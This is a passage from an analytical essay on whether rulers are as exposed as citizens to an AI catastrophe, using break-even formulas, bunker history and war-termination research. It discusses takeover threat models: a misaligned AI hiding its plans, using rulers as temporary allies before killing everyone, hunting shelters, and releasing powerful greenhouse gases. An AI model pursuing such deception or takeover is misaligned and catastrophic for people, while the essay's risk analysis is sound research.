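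Greenblatt estimates about an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a slight wish to spare people. Training might give it some concern for them, or it might hope to trade with someone else who cared about them, such as aliens it met later. After allowing for AIs that are impatient, make mistakes or compete with one another, he estimates about a 70 percent chance that such a motive exists and is enough to spare people.

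Nate Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them all. It could burn plants and animals for energy, or surround the sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth to freeze. It would also have reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence that might compete with it, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Trade would not protect them for long, because the AI could eventually use their atoms to build a better trading partner.

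In a comment on that essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill billions. He calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and said people would spend much more than that on goals such as preserving nature or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought people were more likely to die in a war between AIs, in which each side might need to seize resources quickly to win, than from an AI's total indifference. A fairly weak AI might also kill people because it had no other way to protect itself from them.

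Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a little concern for people is very hard to produce in an AI. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agreed that a tiny amount would be enough to spare us, but said that creating it is as hard as making an AI care about us completely. By analogy, someone would have to write all of Windows 11 to make a program that behaved like it only occasionally.

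In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's other preferences could distort any concern it had for humans. It might keep people alive but edit them to suit itself. Soares gave a similar example in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, a 2025 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast: people who cared a little about wolves bred them into dogs.

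Some of this dispute is about what counts as survival, but Greenblatt would also count many such edits as death. He and Soares mainly disagree about how likely an AI is to develop the right kind of concern, which no experiment has settled. In the comments on Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 percent. Soares wrote in the same comments that he was not highly confident that humanity would have no future at all, since an AI might, for example, sell records of people's minds to aliens.

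*John Clark Levin's Shortform* discusses Greenblatt's estimate. Levin expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, with an 8 percent chance of anything in between. If an AI took over, he thinks it would kill about 89 percent of people on average. He argues that people would fight back if the oceans began to boil, and that an AI would then have reason to exterminate them. Once armies, hospitals and factories had failed, little would limit the deaths. Levin's view supports the shared-exposure argument more than Greenblatt's does, because a ruler could not count on surviving a disaster that left hardly anyone alive.

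Vermeer's team asked instead what an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed. The team did find one method that would leave nowhere on Earth to hide, which was releasing a few hundred million tons of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide.

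Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI in control would not need to kill everyone quickly, since it might have billions of years to finish. A ruler who survived the takeover would therefore not necessarily be safe.

### Would a misaligned AI keep rulers in place?

A misaligned AI might at first find a working government useful. Until it had enough robots, it would need people to run power stations and build factories, and they would be more likely to cooperate if the orders came from a ruler they already obeyed. In one ending of AI 2027, the AI leaves the US government in place until the country has built enough robots, then kills everyone.

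In another scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a misaligned AI seeks support from the leaders of several dozen countries. It offers to help them keep up with the United States while it weighs a takeover against a deal that would give it resources later. Greenblatt likewise suggests that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies "for some transitional period".

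These are guesses about machines that don't exist yet, but human conquerors have behaved in similar ways. After Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, Pizarro let him keep giving orders to his subjects, who collected a huge ransom of gold and silver. The Spanish executed Atahualpa the next year, after most of the ransom had arrived. The British treated hundreds of Indian princes much better, leaving them their palaces and some local power until 1947. But the British needed local allies for generations, while an AI that could build robots might need human allies for only a few years.

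Once the AI no longer needed people's obedience, a ruler would have little to offer it. He would also be more dangerous to it than most citizens, because he could order an attack on its data centers or pay for a rival AI. An AI trying to kill only its most serious opponents might kill him first.

The ruler could not enforce an AI's promise of protection. Jackson and Morelli found the same problem with paying a country that could take the money and attack anyway. The ruler would have more reason to trust the promise if the AI had a lasting preference for keeping its word, or if it feared that other AIs would punish it for cheating.

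A ruler would therefore probably gain little from an AI takeover in the long run. But an old ruler might be satisfied with a few more years in power, and an AI that offered him those years could persuade him to give it access to his army. His citizens would then bear the consequences without having gained anything from the deal.

### When fewer disasters are total

A small change to the break-even formula shows how much survivors matter. As before, *u*₀ is the value of a person's present life, *u*₁ is its value after success, and death has a value of 0. Let *t* be the chance that a disaster, if one happens, kills everyone. Let *s* be the average value of the person's life after a disaster with survivors, allowing for the chance that the person is not one of them. That person will accept a chance of disaster *x* as long as

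*x* < (*u*₁ − *u*₀) / (*u*₁ − (1 − *t*) · *s*)

Suppose a ruler and a citizen both have lives worth 10 now and 12 after success, so that they differ only in how they would fare in a partial loss. The ruler's life would then be worth 8 on average, and the citizen's 3. With these invented values, the highest chance of disaster that each would accept is:

| Share of disasters that kill everyone (*t*) | Ruler | Citizen |
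|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 17% |
| 75% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 19% |
| 25% | 33% | 21% |
| 0% | 50% | 22% |

If every disaster would kill everyone, the ruler and the citizen accept the same risk. If only a quarter would, which is roughly Greenblatt's estimate for an AI takeover, the ruler would go ahead despite a 30 percent chance of disaster and the citizen would not.

Unequal gains make the difference larger. The ambitious ruler in the earlier example, whose life would be worth 15 after success, would accept a 33 percent risk of disaster if every disaster killed everyone, but a 56 percent risk if only a quarter of them did.

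The ruler tolerates more risk than the citizen only if he does better than the citizen in a partial loss. This assumption is reasonable for a pandemic or the early stages of gradual disempowerment, but doubtful for an AI takeover. If a takeover left him as badly off as the citizen, both would accept 21 percent. If he thought life without power was worth nothing, he would accept only 17 percent, making him more cautious than the citizen.

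Rulers and citizens may also want different precautions. Suppose the project is going ahead and the government can afford only one of two safety measures, which cost the same and are equally likely to work. The first would turn a total disaster into a partial one, which is worth 8 to the ruler and 3 to the citizen under the values in the table. The second would turn a partial disaster into a success, which is worth 4 to the ruler and 9 to the citizen. The ruler would choose the first measure and the citizen the second.

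## What bunkers and official protection can and cannot do

A shelter can protect a ruler without making his citizens any safer. How much this weakens the shared-exposure argument depends on which disasters a shelter would work against, and for how long.

### What governments have built for their leaders

Continuity of government means keeping a state's leadership alive and in command during a disaster. The American system includes underground shelters, aircraft that can serve as command posts, and a legal order of succession to the presidency. When the president addresses Congress, one cabinet member stays away in case everyone in the room dies.

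The White House built a bomb shelter under its East Wing for Franklin Roosevelt during the Second World War. Vice President Dick Cheney and other officials took cover there on September 11, 2001, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's ballroom fight sheds new light on an underground White House bunker* (2026). The Washington Post's *Secret White House bunker undercuts Trump’s ballroom lawsuit, ex-officials say* (2026) reports that the government secretly built a second, nuclear-proof facility deep underground after those attacks.

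In October 2025 Donald Trump's administration began demolishing the East Wing to make room for a ballroom, and CNN later reported that the work had removed the old shelter. Trump told reporters that the military was building a "big complex" under the ballroom. Michigan Public reported that the features he listed included bomb shelters, a hospital, secure air handling and defenses against biological attack. When preservationists sued to stop the ballroom, the government argued that the whole project would serve as a "safe room" for the presidency, according to ABC News' *Trump calls White House ballroom a 'military complex' in Supreme Court bid* (2026). CBS News' *Supreme Court continues to allow construction of Trump's White House ballroom* reported that the Court voted five to four to let construction continue.

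For three decades the United States also had a shelter for Congress under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia. The journalist Ted Gup exposed it in 1992. Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House, said he had lost interest in it when he learned that his wife would not be going with him. Yudkowsky and Soares expect leaders to fear for their children, and a shelter that excludes leaders' families does little to ease that fear.

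The Soviet Union built on a much larger scale. In 1988 the US defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, described shelters hundreds of yards under Moscow with months of supplies, and a secret subway line to an airfield 17 miles away. The shelters had room for the country's top political, military and secret police officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underground Shelters Built for Soviet Leaders*. Carlucci was defending a military budget at the time, but American intelligence agencies had secretly reached similar conclusions. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986) estimated that Soviet planners wanted to protect about 179,000 officials and had more than 1,000 sites for them outside the cities.

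Soviet civil defense plans put leaders first, essential workers second and everyone else third. The CIA estimated that the shelters could hold 11.2 percent of the urban population. Most of the others would have had to leave the cities before the bombs fell. An earlier CIA study, summarized in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, found enough blast shelter for virtually all the leaders. Citizens expected little protection. They called their civil defense classes *grob*, which means "coffin" and is formed from the first letters of the Russian words for civil defense. After a false air-raid alert in the city of Perm in 1988, residents found many shelters locked, flooded or full of mosquitoes, according to Time's *Moscow's Secret Plans*.

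China may be building the largest complex of all. Satellite images obtained by the Financial Times show a construction site of about 1,500 acres, 30 kilometers from Beijing. American intelligence believes it will be a wartime command center far larger than the Pentagon, according to Report's *China building huge new wartime military command center in Beijing* (2025). But UNN's *China builds huge new military command center in Beijing* reported that Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank, said the site was big enough to be an administrative complex or a training center, and that other experts doubted the ground was suitable for bunkers.

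Having a bunker does not show that a leader is willing to take the risk it protects him from. Soviet leaders had the best shelters in the world but did not want to use them. Carlucci thought the shelters proved that these leaders did not really believe a nuclear war was unwinnable, despite what Gorbachev had signed in Geneva. But later studies, cited in National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), found that the Soviet leadership knew neither side could win and had little confidence that the country would survive.

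A shelter can even make a leader more careful. Many warnings of incoming missiles have been false, and a president who expects to survive an attack can wait to find out whether a warning is real, instead of having to decide at once for fear of dying within minutes.

### Aiming at the leaders

If Soviet leaders felt safe underground, the United States could try to make them feel less safe. A 1978 Pentagon review concluded that the Soviets seriously planned to survive and win a nuclear war. On July 25, 1980, President Jimmy Carter signed a secret order, *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, usually called PD-59. Carter wanted to be able to aim most of an initial response at military forces and the means of controlling them. He also ordered separate options for attacking the Soviet "political control system", either immediately or after a long delay.

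American guidance from 1974 had already included political and military leaders among the targets, but the weapons to reach them took longer to develop. In 1988 Carlucci said the United States was developing several weapons that could destroy the bunkers "at a fraction of the cost" of building them.

President Carter's advisers disagreed about what Soviet leaders feared most. At a meeting in April 1979, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and secretary of state Cyrus Vance thought it was the threat to the Soviet population. Defense secretary Harold Brown, who favored targeting the military and leadership, disagreed. Nobody at the meeting could have settled the question, because an attack on Soviet cities and industry would also have destroyed the state its leaders ran.

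When newspapers revealed the directive in August 1980, Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to "turn off the war" if American missiles destroyed the Soviet command centers. Soviet submarine crews and missile officers might go on firing with nobody able to order them to stop. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, worried that leaders who thought they were about to be killed would feel more vulnerable in a crisis and could be quicker to launch. By 1985 the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, which let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if an attack cut them off from their leaders. This system made killing the leaders less useful, but it also made an accident harder to stop.

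Carter's planners had partly allowed for Stone's objection by including the delay, since holding back the attack on the political leadership would leave somebody in Moscow who could negotiate. But a Soviet leader who knew about the delay would also know that he might survive the first days of a war that killed millions of his citizens. The threat can deter leaders only if it puts them in danger, but they also have to survive long enough to end a war once it has started.

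### Fisher's knife

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and former wartime pilot, wanted presidents to feel the danger to other people. *Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?* (Galchen, 2025) describes the "quite simple" suggestion he made in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1981. An officer follows the president everywhere with a case containing the nuclear launch codes. Fisher proposed implanting the codes in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart instead. The volunteer would carry a butcher knife, and a president who wanted to launch would first have to kill him with it.

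*Presidential murder as a deterrent to nuclear war* explains Fisher's point that a president discussing a nuclear strike in a staff meeting is far from the people it would kill. Friends at the Pentagon were appalled by his idea. In the passage quoted by the blogger siawyoung, they objected that killing someone would distort the president's judgment and that he "might never push the button", which Fisher would have seen as a point in the idea's favor.

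His proposal would have worked on the president's feelings, as *The Day After* may have worked on Reagan's, without putting the president in any danger. It would therefore have restrained a squeamish president much more than a brutal one. Stalin signed lists condemning thousands of people to death, and killing a single volunteer would probably not have troubled him. The Pentagon's objection also has some merit, because an enemy who was sure that the president could not kill the volunteer might stop fearing retaliation.

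The idea is even harder to apply to AI. A nuclear launch needs one person's order, but a government might approve a dangerous AI project through years of budgets, permits and contracts, none of which feels like killing anybody.

### What a shelter adds to the break-even risk

The break-even formula can show how much a shelter might change a ruler's choice. As before, *u*₀ is the value of his present life, *u*₁ is its value after success, and death is worth 0. Let *s* now be the chance that he survives a disaster, and *b* the value of his life afterwards. If the chance of disaster is *x*, the gamble is worth

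(1 − *x*) · *u*₁ + *x* · *s* · *b*

He prefers this to the present as long as

*x* < (*u*₁ − *u*₀) / (*u*₁ − *s* · *b*)

Without a shelter, the ambitious ruler from the earlier example (*u*₀ = 10, *u*₁ = 15) would accept a 33 percent risk. Suppose a shelter gives him an even chance of surviving to a life worth 6. His break-even risk is then 5/12, or 42 percent. Other shelters would give other results:

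| Value of life afterwards (*b*) | 25% chance of survival | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than death) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 (hunger, darkness and fear) | 34% | 36% | 38% |
| 6 (safe but much poorer) | 37% | 42% | 52% |
| 9 (almost as good as now) | 39% | 48% | 72% |

A bunker's value to a ruler depends as much on the quality of life afterwards as on his chance of surviving. A ruler with a 90 percent chance of surviving to a miserable life would accept less risk than one with a 50 percent chance of a tolerable life. Leadership targeting lowers the chance of survival. If American missiles cut it from 50 to 10 percent, with *b* at 6, the ruler's break-even risk would fall from 42 to 35 percent.

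A ruler who expected to gain only as much from AI as a citizen, from 10 to 11, would accept up to a 9 percent risk of catastrophe without protection. A 50 percent chance of surviving the catastrophe, to a life worth 6, would raise that limit to 12.5 percent.

### How long a shelter would have to work

Whether these numbers describe anything real depends on the disaster. The table gives rough judgments for a well-built government shelter.

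| Hazard | How long the shelter must work | What the ruler would find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear blast and fallout | Weeks | A ruined capital, and help from any region that escaped |
| Nuclear winter | Years | Few living citizens and poor harvests |
| Pandemic | Months or years | Intact cities with too few people to run them |
| Failed infrastructure | Until somebody rebuilds it | Nobody making fuel, medicine or spare parts |
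| Hostile superintelligence | Forever | A world under the AI's control |

Shelters work best against the threats they were designed for, blast and fallout. Deep rock protects against blast unless a weapon hits close by. Radiation from fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is roughly a thousandth of what it was after one hour. Supplies for a few months, like those in the Soviet shelters, would be plenty.

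Bunker supplies would run out during a nuclear winter, when smoke could ruin harvests for years. The CIA estimated that full sheltering and evacuation could reduce immediate Soviet casualties from at least 162 million to at least 30 million. But it counted only casualties from the blast, radiation and about six weeks of fallout, and left out those from hunger and disease.

A small group could store enough food for a decade. One adult needs about 220 kilograms of grain a year, so 100 people would need 220 metric tons, which would fit in a modest warehouse. Feeding all 179,000 Soviet officials for that long would have taken nearly 400,000 tons. A ruler might therefore be able to save himself and his inner circle but not the bureaucracy he governed through.

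A ruler might do better to move to an island than to rely on a bunker. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study catastrophic risks, concluded in 2022 that Australia, New Zealand and a few other island countries could probably still grow enough food for their people in a nuclear winter. But an American or Chinese ruler who fled there would be a foreigner with no army and no obvious claim to the food.

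Isolation can work very well against a pandemic. In 1918 American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and had no deaths from influenza, while neighboring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. But a shelter must close before anyone infected gets in and stay closed until there is a vaccine or the disease dies out. Some engineered organisms might never die out, so a ruler hiding from them might never be able to come out. In 2024, for example, a group of biologists warned that mirror bacteria, built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life, might evade immune defenses and spread through soil and water.

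A shelter is hard to maintain if the outside world stops working, because pumps and air filters break and the factories that made them may be gone. It is also hard to seal people off for long. In 1991 eight volunteers entered Biosphere 2, a sealed set of artificial habitats in Arizona, for two years. Oxygen fell from about 21 percent of the air to 14 percent, and the managers had to pump more in. The volunteers had engineers outside to help them, which people in a shelter might not have after a catastrophe.

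The ruler would also depend on his guards. The writer Douglas Rushkoff described a 2017 meeting with five very rich men who wanted to know how to keep control of their security forces once money became worthless. They considered locks on the food supply that only they could open, collars that would punish disobedience, and robot guards. A ruler would have the same problem, though some of his officers might stay loyal out of duty. Robots that obeyed only him would solve it, but he couldn't count on their obedience if the disaster had started with robots disobeying.

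Researchers who study refuges mostly ask whether a few people could restart humanity, rather than whether a ruler could survive in one. Robin Hanson, an economist, suggested in 2008 that a refuge for around 100 people might be enough. Nick Beckstead, then at the University of Oxford, was more doubtful in 2015. He argued that purpose-built refuges would make the difference only in a narrow set of disasters, partly because government bunkers, submarines and remote communities already exist. The disaster would have to be bad enough to kill everyone else but mild enough to leave a world the survivors could live in. A refuge would help a ruler in a similarly narrow range of disasters. He also wants to enjoy his life and keep his power, and a refuge is even less likely to secure those than his survival.

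Against a hostile superintelligence, a bunker may make no difference to whether a ruler survives. An AI trying to kill everyone could search for shelters, block their air supply or wait for the food to run out. It could probably find their locations in the records of the contractors who built them. Even an AI that did not look for shelters could kill the people inside by making the surface unlivable. If the AI meant to leave people alive, as in some of the partial losses that Greenblatt and others describe, a ruler would gain little from a bunker.

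But a ruler can't choose which disaster an AI race will cause. Suppose half of the possible disasters are nuclear wars, in which the ambitious ruler's shelter gives him an even chance of a life worth 6, and half are takeovers that kill him for certain. The average of *s* · *b* is then 1.5, and he would accept a 37 percent risk of disaster, compared with 33 percent without the shelter. A bunker that is useless against an AI takeover could therefore still make him slightly more willing to race.

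### What AI company heads say about their own refuges

The heads of AI companies can afford shelters too, and they know more than most people about what a shelter would have to keep out. In a 2016 *New Yorker* profile by Tad Friend, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. The dangers he had in mind included an engineered virus, nuclear war and an attack by AI.

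When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* asked Altman about a bunker in October 2023, he said he had "structures", but that none of it would help if AGI went wrong. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that he had reinforced concrete basements, which he would not call a bunker. He said he was thinking of building something better because people were dropping bombs again, not because of AI.

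Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to have been worried about threats from people too. Fortune (2025) reported, from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, that in 2023 he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and said that going into it would be optional. He thought governments would want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection.

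In a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article, Maureen Dowd reported that Elon Musk had told Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, that a colony on Mars would give people somewhere to go if AI turned against them. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has an underground shelter on his estate in Hawaii. He told Bloomberg in 2024 that it was like a basement, and a storm shelter is sensible in Hawaii. None of these men has said he expects to survive an AI takeover underground, and Altman has said roughly the opposite. Their refuges are better explained by rich people's wish to protect themselves against wars, storms and epidemics, so they are poor evidence that these men feel safe from the worst outcome.

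### When wealth delays the harm

In a slow decline, ordinary wealth can protect people much as a shelter does in a sudden disaster. *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) models a society with four variables: the numbers of commoners and elites, the state of nature and a store of wealth. Commoners turn natural resources into wealth, and both groups live on it. In normal times, a commoner consumes just enough to live on, and a member of the elite consumes *κ* times as much.

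Let *w* be the store of wealth, and *w*\* the level below which people have to cut back. When *w* falls below *w*\*, everyone cuts back in the same proportion:

- a commoner consumes *w* / *w*\* of what a person needs to live
- a member of the elite consumes *κ* · *w* / *w*\* of it

Famine begins for a group when its members get less than they need. For commoners, that happens as soon as wealth, *w*, drops below *w*\*. For elites who consume 10 times as much, it happens only when wealth falls below a tenth of *w*\*, and by then commoners are getting less than a tenth of what they need. For elites who consume 100 times as much, the threshold is a hundredth of *w*\*. By then too few workers may be left to support anyone, in which case the elites die out too.

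Motesharrei and colleagues suggest that this delay helps explain why the elites of Rome and the Maya cities carried on as usual while their societies were failing. They conclude that either inequality or overuse of nature can cause a collapse, and that a society can avoid collapse by using resources at a sustainable rate and sharing them fairly.

Critics attacked the model for its simplicity. WSWS (2014), a socialist news site, called its disregard for history a fatal flaw and argued that no single mathematical explanation could fit every society, least of all a capitalist world of more than seven billion people. The model is also hard to use as evidence about rulers, because nobody in it makes decisions. Each worker depletes nature at a fixed rate, so the elites would not change course even if they went hungry on the first day. The equations do produce a delay before harm reaches the elites,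 but the idea that this delay makes them slow to respond is the modelers' interpretation.

That interpretation is plausible for gradual disempowerment, where rulers would gain from the early stages and lose control only later. Unlike a bunker, wealth in the model never saves the elites from a complete collapse and only keeps them comfortable for longer. A ruler who waited until he was suffering too might no longer have the means to act.

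## When losing power is as bad for a ruler as extinction

A bunker or a fortune can make a ruler safer than his citizens in a disaster, but after a defeat he may be in more danger than they are. When East Germany joined West Germany in October 1990, its 16 million people became citizens of a richer and freer country, although many of them lost their jobs. Erich Honecker, who had led East Germany until the year before, later stood trial for the deaths of people his guards had shot at the border.

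A ruler who expects death or prison after a defeat might accept a risk of extinction that would horrify his citizens, even though extinction would kill him too.

### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists say a leader is "gambling for resurrection" when he keeps fighting a losing war because he would lose office if he made peace but might keep it if his luck turned. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, argue that the problem arises because a head of government usually knows much more than the public about whether a war is worth fighting, so citizens have to judge him by the result. Removing leaders who lose wars discourages reckless ones from starting them, but it also gives a leader whose war is going badly a reason to continue it after a well-informed public would have stopped. Citizens will also sometimes remove a leader who made the best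 possible decision but was unlucky.

The prospect of punishment makes the gamble more tempting. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compares democracies, dictatorships and the mixed regimes that fall between them. He finds that only leaders of mixed regimes are likely to lose power and face exile, prison or death after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one. They gain little by settling for a moderate defeat, so the wars they lose last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides.

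An example with invented values shows why. A leader can accept a moderate defeat now or fight on. If he fights on, he has a 20 percent chance of saving his position and an 80 percent chance of a disastrous defeat. He values staying in power at 10, a peaceful retirement at 6, and prison or death at 0.

| Leader | After a moderate defeat | After a disastrous defeat | Value of settling | Value of fighting on |
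|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator with loyal police | Stays in power | Prison or death | 10 | 2 |
| Elected president | Retires | Retires | 6 | 6.8 |
| Leader of a mixed regime | Prison or death | Prison or death | 0 | 2 |

The dictator settles, but the other two fight on because a bigger defeat would be no worse for them. If fighting on could also start a nuclear war that killed everyone, the president would settle once that risk reached 12 percent. The leader of the mixed regime would still fight on at any risk short of certainty.

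Leaders may gamble even when the public knows as much as they do. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) models the outcome of a war as a number between 0, the worst for the country, and 1, the best. A leader stays in office if he keeps the support of more than half of the people who can remove him, and each of them is more likely to support him if the war ends well.

Suppose there are 200 such people, and each one's chance of supporting the leader equals the outcome of the war. If he settles at 0.4, he has less than a 10 percent chance of staying in office. If he orders an offensive that is equally likely to end at 0.3 or 0.5, the country does no better on average, but his chance of staying rises to about 25 percent. At 0.6 he would be more than 90 percent likely to stay, and a similar offensive would cut that to about 75 percent. A leader who avoids such an offensive when he is winning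 can therefore have reason to order one when he is losing.

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany in the winter of 1916–17. Its leaders badly wanted a peace good enough to keep them in power, and Britain would not offer one. They ordered their submarines to sink merchant ships without warning, although they knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, which it did in April 1917.

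### What happens to leaders who lose power

How much a ruler has to fear from losing office depends on how he loses it. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) covers 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. Only 8 percent of those who left office by the normal rules, for example by losing an election, suffered exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 80 percent of those who lost office irregularly, mostly through coups and revolts. Of the leaders who lost office irregularly, about 41 percent went into exile, 22 percent went to prison and 18 percent died.

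Defeat in war made an irregular removal more likely but had no clear effect on the chance of a regular one. Goemans suggests that officers may overthrow a defeated leader to save their own careers or to block a peace treaty that would shrink the army. A bad defeat also convinces potential rebels that others will join them.

These figures suggest that defeat is dangerous, but they don't show that it is usually as bad as death. Exile is the most common punishment, and it can be pleasant. Kaiser Wilhelm II spent his in a Dutch country house. The Bolsheviks, however, shot Tsar Nicholas II with his wife and children. Goemans argues that German and Russian leaders fought on in the First World War when they knew they were losing because they feared what would happen to them after a defeat. Those leaders could not have known in advance which of them would escape punishment.

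Researchers also disagree about whether losing a war is more dangerous for democratic leaders, who answer to voters, or for dictators. Sarah Croco and Jessica Weeks argue in *War outcomes and leader tenure* (2016) that the danger depends on whether people blame the leader for getting into the war and whether the country's institutions leave him open to removal. A ruler who had started an AI race would be easier to blame for losing it than one who had inherited it.

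The prospect of a comfortable exile can persuade a ruler to stop fighting. Idi Amin of Uganda sent troops into Tanzania in 1978, after part of his army had mutinied. When Tanzanian forces and Ugandan exiles marched on his capital the next year, he fled and eventually settled in Saudi Arabia. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric contrasts Amin with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who fought to the death in 2011 although several states had offered him refuge. The International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Gaddafi that June, so he had reason to doubt that any refuge would last.

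### Castro's letter and Hitler's order

On the night of October 26, 1962, Fidel Castro went to the Soviet embassy in Havana and dictated a letter to Nikita Khrushchev. He expected an American attack within one to three days, more likely an air strike than an invasion. But if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. He said such an invasion would be the moment to eliminate the danger forever, however harsh and terrible the solution.

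Khrushchev replied on October 30 that Castro was proposing a first strike, which would have started a nuclear world war and made Cuba suffer terribly. Castro answered that he had meant the Soviets should act only once an invasion had begun. At a conference in Havana in 1992, he told Robert McNamara that he would have agreed to using nuclear weapons against an invasion and had expected Cuba to disappear as a result.

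Castro fits the argument in one important way, because an American occupation would have ended his rule and quite possibly his life, and he was willing to risk everyone's life if it came. But he did not expect a nuclear war to save him or his government, so he was not gambling for resurrection. He also believed that an invasion would lead to nuclear war whatever he did, which made striking first seem less bad. In his letters he presented the destruction of Cuba as a sacrifice for socialism, and many of his supporters may have agreed with him. In 2010 he told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that it had not been worth it.

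On March 19, 1945, with Allied armies inside Germany, Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industry and supplies in the country that the enemy might use. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, had urged him to leave people what they would need to live after the war. According to a letter Speer wrote ten days later, Hitler replied that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too, and that there was no reason to consider what Germans would need to survive, because the best of them were already dead.

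Speer had reason to make himself look good, but the order itself shows how little Hitler cared about what his citizens would have left. The order is a poor example of gambling, though, because wrecking German bridges and power stations had almost no chance of winning the war. The Ardennes offensive of December 1944 is a much better example. Hitler spent his last reserves trying to split the western Allies, and when the attack failed he had fewer troops to defend Germany.

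Both men also needed other people to act for them. Khrushchev controlled the missiles in Cuba and had to consider his own country. Speer and many officers, local officials and factory managers obstructed the demolitions. A ruler whose AI systems carried out every order would not face that resistance.

### Adding defeat to the break-even risk

The break-even formula for a choice between the present and a gamble leaves out the danger that a rival will win. Let *u*₀ again be the value of a person's present life and *u*₁ its value after success, with death worth 0. Let *d* be the value of life after a defeat, and *r* the chance that holding back leads to one. Holding back is then worth

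(1 − *r*) · *u*₀ + *r* · *d*

If racing kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise succeeds, it is worth (1 − *x*) · *u*₁. The person prefers to race as long as

*x* < 1 − [(1 − *r*) · *u*₀ + *r* · *d*] / *u*₁

Suppose the ambitious ruler from the earlier example, whose life is worth 10 now and 15 after success, values defeat at 0, the same as extinction. The citizen's life is worth 10 now, 11 after success and 8 after defeat. If holding back brings defeat half the time, it is worth 5 to the ruler and 9 to the citizen. The ruler will accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 5/15, or 67 percent, and the citizen up to 1 − 9/11, or 18 percent.

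| Chance that holding back brings defeat (*r*) | Ruler who values defeat at 0 | Same ruler with a safe exile worth 8 | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 9% |
| 25% | 50% | 37% | 14% |
| 50% | 67% | 40% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 47% | 27% |

A ruler can be this reckless without being ambitious. A ruler who expected to gain only as much from success as the citizen, but who valued defeat at 0, would accept a 55 percent risk when *r* is one half.

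A bunker raises the ruler's break-even risk because it makes a failed gamble less bad for the ruler, which is also how ordinary protection makes people careless. A safe exile lowers the break-even risk, since the ruler has less to lose by not gambling. Japan's surrender in August 1945 may be an example of this second effect. Its government asked for a guarantee of the emperor's position, and the Allied reply implied that he could stay for the time being. Hirohito accepted and remained on the throne until 1989. Historians disagree about how much the reply mattered, since two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion had just given Japan other reasons to surrender.

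The figures depend on several assumptions:

- **Racing removes the risk of defeat.** A ruler who races either succeeds or dies with everyone else.
- **The rival's AI is safe.** If it had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, holding back would be worth less to the citizen, whose break-even risk would rise from 18 to 25 percent. The ruler's would stay at 67 percent, because he already counts defeat as no better than death.
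- **The ruler cares about nothing that would outlive him.** If knowing that his children would survive made defeat worth 3 to him instead of 0, he would accept 57 percent.
- **Citizens could live fairly well after a defeat.** People who expected a conqueror to murder or enslave them might also value defeat at 0, and the citizen in the example would then accept 55 percent.

The ruler's value of 0 for losing is also uncertain, because nobody has lost a race to superintelligence. A victorious rival might leave him in charge of a weaker country, or let him live in luxurious exile at almost no cost to itself.

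### Enmity in an AI race

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, includes the fear of losing in a model of AI development. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

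Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the other team gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average by staying behind. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also about what winning would then be worth to it. It stays behind only if

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

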